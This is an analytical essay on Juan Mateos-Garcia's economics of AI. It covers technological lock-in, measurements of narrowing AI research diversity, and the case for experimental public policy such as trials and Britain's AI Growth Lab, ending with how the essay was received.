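The decline in hiring may also set each employer's interests against those of employers as a group. Autor and Manyika warn that when AI does the work of junior staff, fewer people get the practice they need to become experts. Each firm can save money by training fewer beginners and hope to recruit experienced people from elsewhere. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit.

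None of this settles whether Mateos-Garcia was right about car-hailing and e-commerce. He objected mainly to insecure and closely monitored work in those industries, and jobs can get worse even if their number stays the same.

### How one technology becomes hard to leave

Mateos-Garcia introduces lock-in with the example of the combustion engine. He wonders what its early engineers and planners would have done had they known about pollution, congestion and climate change. Steam and electric cars were also available at the time. But as more people bought petrol cars, it became more worthwhile to invest in fuel stations, mechanics and better petrol engines, and those investments made petrol cars still more attractive.

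An invented example shows how this can trap people in a worse technology. Each of 100 researchers chooses between method A, which gives a benefit of 5, and method B, which gives 8. Either method gives an extra 1 for every ten people using it, because they share tools and data. Each researcher gets 18 if everybody uses B, compared with 15 if everybody uses A. But if 80 happen to start with A, it gives 13 and B gives only 10, so the remaining 20 have a reason to choose A too. Once everybody uses A, nobody will switch to B on their own.

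Unlike people in the automator's dilemma, these researchers would keep an agreement to switch, because nobody would gain by going back. In practice, they may not know that B is better until someone has spent years developing it. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) cites a model by Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even though society would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative. Much of the benefit from that work would go to people other than the researchers who did it.

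Deep learning gained its advantage partly by luck. Its main ideas dated from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and suitable hardware, crucially graphics processing units, which had been developed for video games. Early successes then attracted investment in more data and computing, which improved deep learning further. Mateos-Garcia sees a similar process in digital platforms, which become hard to displace once users expect free, personalised services.

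### Evidence on the narrowing of research

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research was becoming less varied. They identified about 100,000 AI papers among 1.84 million arXiv papers published up to August 2020. They started with the papers in four categories devoted to AI and machine learning, then added papers from other fields that used AI terms unusually often. As in their 2018 study, they used a program to find topics, such as medical imaging or online advertising. It found more than 550 usable topics and estimated the mix of topics in each paper.

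They measured the diversity of these topics in three ways:

- Balance is higher when research is spread evenly over the topics and lower when a few topics dominate.
- Weitzman diversity adds up the distances between topics, treating topics as far apart if they rarely occur in the same paper. It ignores how popular each topic is.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines popularity and distance. It is roughly the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

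Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly before it generally levelled off. The broad pattern held when the researchers changed how they selected papers, used a different program to find topics, or took the same number of papers from each year. In a related essay for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger date the stagnation to the mid-2010s and attribute it to growing concentration on a few deep learning topics. They had expected so many new papers to broaden the field, since 60 per cent of those they studied appeared after 2018.

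In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, those with a company author covered a less diverse range of subjects on every measure. Companies favoured subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and the chips used for deep learning, while universities did relatively more research on health, law and ethics. However, some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also researched a narrow range of subjects for their size.

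The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared the research of 188 organisations between 2018 and 2020, adjusting for how much each published. Of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations, 15 suggested that companies' research was narrower, but only five were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The OECD essay presents this result with more confidence than the figures justify.

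Company papers received about twice as many citations as others, even after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic, and 60 per cent of company papers had a university co-author. Companies may therefore influence what academics study. But they may simply do better work or choose better collaborators, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect.

They admit other limits. They relied on one collection of papers, which omits research that companies keep secret. Some diversity may be useless, for instance if academics stick to old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for new ones. Relative measures may also understate the range of ideas in a fast-growing field. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger go further and concede that concentrating on deep learning might be efficient, because it saves researchers from pursuing dead ends.

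The data measure the diversity of research topics, whereas Mateos-Garcia feared lock-in to one technique. When researchers first applied deep learning to medical scans, translation and robotics, the range of topics could grow even as more people used the same technique. This may be why diversity rose during the early deep learning boom. The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so they don't cover research since then.

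### Whether deep learning was a dead end

In the Nesta summary, Mateos-Garcia calls deep learning data-hungry, brittle and opaque. He reports that critics fear researchers will keep covering up its faults with more data and computing until they reach a dead end, while society adapts to machines that do not work properly. He gives the example of redesigning cities for unreliable self-driving cars.

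The critics' view has fared badly as a prediction of what deep learning could achieve. AlphaFold, which uses deep learning to predict protein structures, won its designers a Nobel Prize in 2024. Today's coding agents are also built on deep learning, and driverless taxis carry passengers on ordinary streets in some cities. Much of the method's improvement came from more data and computing, which the critics saw as a way of hiding its faults.

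The complaints about brittleness and opacity have held up better, because a capable system can still fail in ways people cannot foresee or explain. Autor and Manyika describe an experiment with CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays that performed better than two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overruled the tool when it was confident and followed it when it was uncertain, and it did little to help them judge when to trust it. More advanced systems have not solved this problem. Anthropic admits that its models may have hidden capabilities, which suggests that even developers do not fully understand their systems.

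The value of keeping alternatives to deep learning is harder to judge. Deep learning's success means that talented researchers would probably achieve less in the short run if they moved to something else. But it also means that more of the economy depends on one family of methods, so a shared weakness could do more damage. Klinger and colleagues recommend measuring these drawbacks and benefits but did not attempt it themselves.

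Alternatives to deep learning can also complement it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with an older technique for searching possible moves. Systems that prove theorems often rely on proof checkers, which come from the symbolic logic tradition that deep learning displaced.

Deep learning was once neglected. A few researchers kept working on neural networks for decades while other methods dominated AI, and the field changed direction when their approach began to work. This history is a good argument for supporting unfashionable research, but it also suggests that lock-in was weaker than Mateos-Garcia feared. Another change would cost more, because companies have since built data centres and designed chips specifically for deep learning.

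## The case for experimental public policy, and how the essay was received

If AI can develop along several trajectories, a government that pays for more of it may speed up progress along a poor one. In the Nesta summary, Mateos-Garcia therefore wants research and innovation policy (including grants, prizes and public laboratories) to put "better AI" ahead of "just more AI". Regulation and ethics would help too, but public research money can influence a technology before there are products to regulate.

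Other critics had already called for better AI on ethical grounds, and Mateos-Garcia adds an economic reason. Developers and buyers ignore much of the harm they cause and much of what others could learn from them, so competition alone may not lead to better AI. He proposes four principles for policy: experimentation, transparency, solidarity and diversity.

### Experiments and shared evidence

Organisations are unsure what AI will do for them, and each would prefer that others pay to find out. Mateos-Garcia wants public bodies to support experiments and share the results widely. The experiments should measure side effects as well as benefits, and identify the skills and working practices that AI systems need.

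Mateos-Garcia takes two models from Nesta's own work. Its Digital R&D funds supported trials of digital technologies and evaluated them thoroughly so that other organisations could learn from the results. The Innovation Growth Lab supports randomised trials of ways to promote innovation. In a single bracketed question, he asks whether it is time for an independent "Artificial Intelligence Growth Lab" to test which uses of algorithms work, but he gives no details of its budget or powers.

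Suppose a city council with 40 housing offices is considering an AI tool that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. The council would first decide what to measure, such as how long tenants wait for repairs to dangerous faults, what the service costs and whether some groups wait longer than others. It would then pick 20 offices at random to use the tool for a year. If managers volunteered instead, the best-run offices might come forward, and the tool would get credit for their good management. Afterwards, the council would compare all 20 offices with the other 20. The comparison would include offices where staff ignored the tool's advice, as Boston's restaurant inspectors did, because the council needs to know what happens when ordinary staff have the tool.

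Suppose tenants everywhere waited nine days for a repair before the trial. During the trial, they wait eight days in offices with the tool and ten in the others, so the tool appears to save two days. But if all 40 offices share the same repair crews, the tool may have brought crews to some tenants sooner by making others wait longer. The average wait is still nine days, and giving the tool to every office might achieve nothing. The council could avoid this by randomising whole districts that have their own crews, but it would then have fewer places to compare, so chance would affect the result more.

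A one-year trial would also miss slow changes. After five years, the staff who could judge a repair without the tool may have retired, and the supplier may hold records the council would need to switch suppliers. Keeping a few offices on the old system would preserve some of those skills, but tenants there would lose out if the tool were good.

Laboratory tests miss even more. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that they can find only an AI system's direct effects, before people have adapted to it. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once it is widely used.

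Real trials can fail for more ordinary reasons. Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha's *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority* describes Grow with AI, a randomised trial of ways to help London's retail and hospitality firms adopt established AI products. The trial offered some firms events and others a caseworker and a voucher, while a control group received only written information. Both supported groups did more towards adopting AI than the control group, but the organisers struggled to recruit firms, and the sample was too small for a robust statistical evaluation.

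Kim, Kim and Koning had more success with *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a randomised trial of 515 fast-growing startups. Buteau summarises the results in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. The researchers guided some founders to look more widely for uses of AI and to reorganise their work around it. Those founders found more uses, gained more customers and earned nearly double the revenue. This supports Mateos-Garcia's view that many firms don't know where to apply AI, and shows that good advice can help. But some of the new customers may have come from rivals outside the trial, and startups can reorganise more easily than hospitals.

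### Transparency and adaptable rules

Mateos-Garcia doubts that voluntary ethics codes will stop sellers from exploiting what buyers don't know. He wants legal requirements for transparency, along with rules on which AI systems organisations may deploy and with what safeguards.

In the earlier fraud-detector example, a safe detector cost 7 to make and was worth 10 to a bank, while an unsafe one was worth only 3. Suppose the law requires an independent audit that costs 1 per detector and reliably distinguishes safe detectors from unsafe ones. The maker of a safe detector now spends 8 and can charge up to 10, so safe detectors can stay on the market.

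Small firms may find such duties harder to afford. In The Gradient, Mateos-Garcia describes a survey by Suk Lee and colleagues, who asked businesses how different kinds of regulation would change their plans to adopt AI. Rules covering all uses of AI discouraged adoption more than rules for particular sectors, and regulation was a bigger barrier for smaller firms. Poorly designed audits could therefore add to the market concentration that worries him.

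To avoid stifling innovation, Mateos-Garcia recommends anticipatory regulation, in which regulators look for suitable rules while a market is still forming. Experiments would help them decide where to let developers proceed without permission and where to control them more tightly. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield suggest a more radical version, which Mateos-Garcia also describes in The Gradient. Governments would license private companies to regulate AI and set them measurable goals, such as keeping accidents below an agreed level. These companies would have a reason to invent better methods of regulation, but the AI industry might capture the companies, and someone would have to oversee them.

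Britain still lacks many of the legal duties that Mateos-Garcia's principle implies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report, identifies gaps in statutory access to AI models, independent verification of safety claims and mandatory reporting of incidents. The committee argues that AI will not spread through the economy if people don't trust it, much as Mateos-Garcia had warned. METR's assessments of Anthropic show that independent scrutiny is possible without such laws, but Anthropic decided what the reviewers could see and publish.

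### Britain's own AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed an institution with almost the same name as the one Mateos-Garcia had suggested. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) describes a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try new products under supervision, here with temporary exemptions from particular rules. Parliament would set "red lines" that no exemption could cross, and the department intended these to include safety, workers' protections and fundamental rights. Supervisors could stop a pilot at any time. If a pilot succeeded, ministers might be able to make the rule change permanent through secondary legislation, which needs less parliamentary scrutiny than a new act.

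In radiology, for example, British law requires a registered professional to take responsibility for interpreting each X-ray, so an AI system can only assist. The lab could suspend that requirement for a few hospitals and monitor the results.

Mateos-Garcia's lab would have been independent and would have compared different uses of AI to find out which worked. The government's lab would select products that existing rules hold back and test whether those rules could be safely relaxed. Both would produce evidence from real use, but Mateos-Garcia also wanted to learn from experiments where AI needs more control, and a lab that only considers exemptions is unlikely to discover that a rule is too weak.

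The two designs also differ in what counts as success. DSIT reports that an earlier sandbox for financial firms brought products to market 40 per cent faster, and expects participants in the new lab to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would otherwise. Neither figure measures whether customers are better off. DSIT traces its proposal to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and the financial sandbox of 2016, and there is no evidence that Mateos-Garcia's essay influenced it.

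The UK government has so far launched a more modest version. Its June 2026 announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, said that four regulators would help firms understand existing rules. Legal requirements stay the same, and taking part does not count as regulatory approval. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's notice, *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services*, gave firms until 27 September to apply, so it is too early to judge the results.

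The UK government still wants to go further. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), which it published in July, sets out plans for a Regulating for Growth Bill that would let ministers suspend legislation for trials. Officials would evaluate each trial and share the lessons, which brings the plan closer to what Mateos-Garcia had in mind. But the guidance does not mention comparison groups, and without one it is hard to tell whether a product did well because of the exemption. In *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), published in September, HM Treasury again promised powers to help businesses test and scale new technologies.

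### Sharing the costs and keeping alternatives

People may know that cheap automated services harm others and still choose them, so better information would not solve the automator's dilemma. Under his third principle, solidarity, Mateos-Garcia therefore calls for negotiation between social groups and changes in customs and institutions. Governments and civic organisations would ask the public what it wants from AI, then use the answers to guide research funding and regulation. He offers the public consultation behind the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, as a model.

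Solidarity also means helping people who lose out. Mateos-Garcia mentions retraining, wider ownership of AI capital and a basic income, but does not settle which would work best. If drivers owned shares in the companies that automated their work, for example, dividends could replace some of their lost pay.

Whether compensation is enough depends on the size of the harm. In the earlier example, 100 people each save 10 by using an automated service, and 20 drivers bear all the costs. If each person's use costs the drivers 8 in total, the drivers together lose 600 after counting their own savings, and the other 80 people gain 800. The winners could compensate the drivers in full and still have 200 left. At the original cost of 15 per person, the drivers lose more than the others gain, so no transfer can make everyone better off, and society would do better to limit the service.

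The British government has begun by funding research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare. This research may help the government decide whom to support, but it doesn't provide that support.

Mateos-Garcia's fourth principle, diversity, is meant to prevent lock-in. Public bodies would monitor AI research and markets for "creeping mono-cultures" and fund alternatives. At the time, Nesta was working with the European Commission on DECODE and Engineroom, projects to develop technology that gives people control of their data. Such technology might support businesses that don't depend on collecting personal data in exchange for free services.

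Variety also gives researchers more ideas to combine, as they did in AlphaGo. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, deep learning drew on computer science and neuroscience.

### Can governments choose a better trajectory?

All of this assumes that a government can recognise better AI, or at least learn to. *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argues that governments usually cannot. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, was still looking for uses for it several years later. A government that restricts a technology to prevent harm may also block benefits that nobody has foreseen.

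EIG applies this argument to the "so-so" automation that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo. To identify such automation in advance, officials would have to predict whether an AI system will replace workers or help them, how much it will raise productivity, and whether new jobs will appear elsewhere in the supply chain. They would also have to guess which later inventions might depend on the system.

Telephone exchanges are EIG's main example. When AT&T introduced mechanical switches, many operators lost their jobs, and those who found other work tended to earn less. But later groups of young women did not suffer lasting harm, and the switches led to the digital equipment behind modern telecommunications. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone. It also fears that large AI companies, which know more than their regulators, would shape any rules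 to keep out smaller rivals.

This is a serious objection to banning or taxing particular kinds of AI. It is weaker against Mateos-Garcia's proposal to fund and test several approaches, which does not require officials to know in advance which is best. His solidarity principle also covers the help for workers that EIG recommends. But officials would still have to choose which alternatives to fund. EIG accepts that governments already shape technology through research grants, but points out that the people awarding them do not try to predict effects on labour demand.

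In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Anton Korinek suggests that applicants for public research money could assess how their inventions would affect different workers. He also recommends lower taxes on labour, possible taxes on technologies that only replace workers, and a role for workers in companies' decisions about technology. He contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate driving jobs, with AI assistants that guide less skilled workers through difficult tasks.

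In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) use a theoretical model to find that such steering is more valuable when social safety nets are less efficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering at first increase, but beyond a certain point they decline and redistributing income becomes more important. Korinek suggests preparing for that stage with public stakes in AI companies or a universal income that grows with income from sources other than work. The model doesn't resolve EIG's doubt about whether officials can tell which inventions to encourage.

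Gans, a co-author of *Prediction Machines*, asks what a regulator should do while still learning whether an AI system is harmful. In his model, the system brings a benefit *b* but may, with probability *µ*, cause damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. Wider use in the first period makes the regulator more likely to discover any damage before the second, and full use is certain to reveal it. If the regulator can then withdraw a harmful system, the expected value of full adoption is *b* − *µd* in the first period and (1 − *µ*)*b* in the second, ignoring the discount that Gans applies to later benefits.

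Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 26 and the probability of damage is 40 per cent. The regulator expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, so it would reject the system if it could learn nothing from using it. But if it can keep a safe system and withdraw a harmful one, it expects to gain 6 in the second period and 5.6 overall. If withdrawal were impossible, full adoption would lose 0.8 over the two periods, but starting at half scale would still gain 1, because the regulator would have an even chance of discovering any damage before expanding.

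This supports early trials of AI systems that a public service can easily withdraw, and smaller trials of those it cannot easily withdraw. The argument for deployment is weaker when laboratory tests can reveal the harm. Gans contrasts his result with work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who assume that knowledge about harm arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the system. They recommend delay when adoption may be irreversible. Gans's result also depends on damage appearing quickly and on a government being willing to abandon a system it has invested in.

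Gans also supports Mateos-Garcia's call for diversity, because a regulator who discovers harm needs an alternative to switch to. His example is nuclear power, where military requirements influenced early choices of technology more than safety or efficiency did. He recommends public funding for neglected kinds of AI even if one kind dominates the market.

Trials and models cannot settle what "better" means, and Mateos-Garcia acknowledges that people disagree about this within countries and even more between them. He fears that competition between the United States, China and the European Union will lead to a race to the bottom in safety and ethics, and proposes setting international standards and sharing lessons from policy experiments. In the council's trial, officials could measure whether the tool saved money at the expense of vulnerable tenants, but they would still have to decide how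 large a saving could justify that.

### Reception

The essay received little visible attention. Mateos-Garcia presented its argument at the Data for Policy conference in 2019, and Canada's Future Skills Centre lists the Nesta essay with its abstract but no comment. The essay appears to have no published reviews. Vannuccini and Prytkova share his concern about early choices that become hard to reverse, but they may not have taken it from him.

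The essay's ideas are easiest to trace in Mateos-Garcia's own later work. In The Gradient in 2020, he complained that economists still paid little attention to algorithmic errors, manipulation and information asymmetries in their large-scale studies, and that most research at the 2019 conference he had attended treated AI as a single technology. He tried to fill part of that gap in his study of research diversity with Klinger.

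In slides from 2022, Mateos-Garcia still presented the complex economics of AI as a way to address what mainstream research left out. His case for steering AI assumes that public money can change the technology's course, and the slides cite a study of that question, *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects of government funding*.
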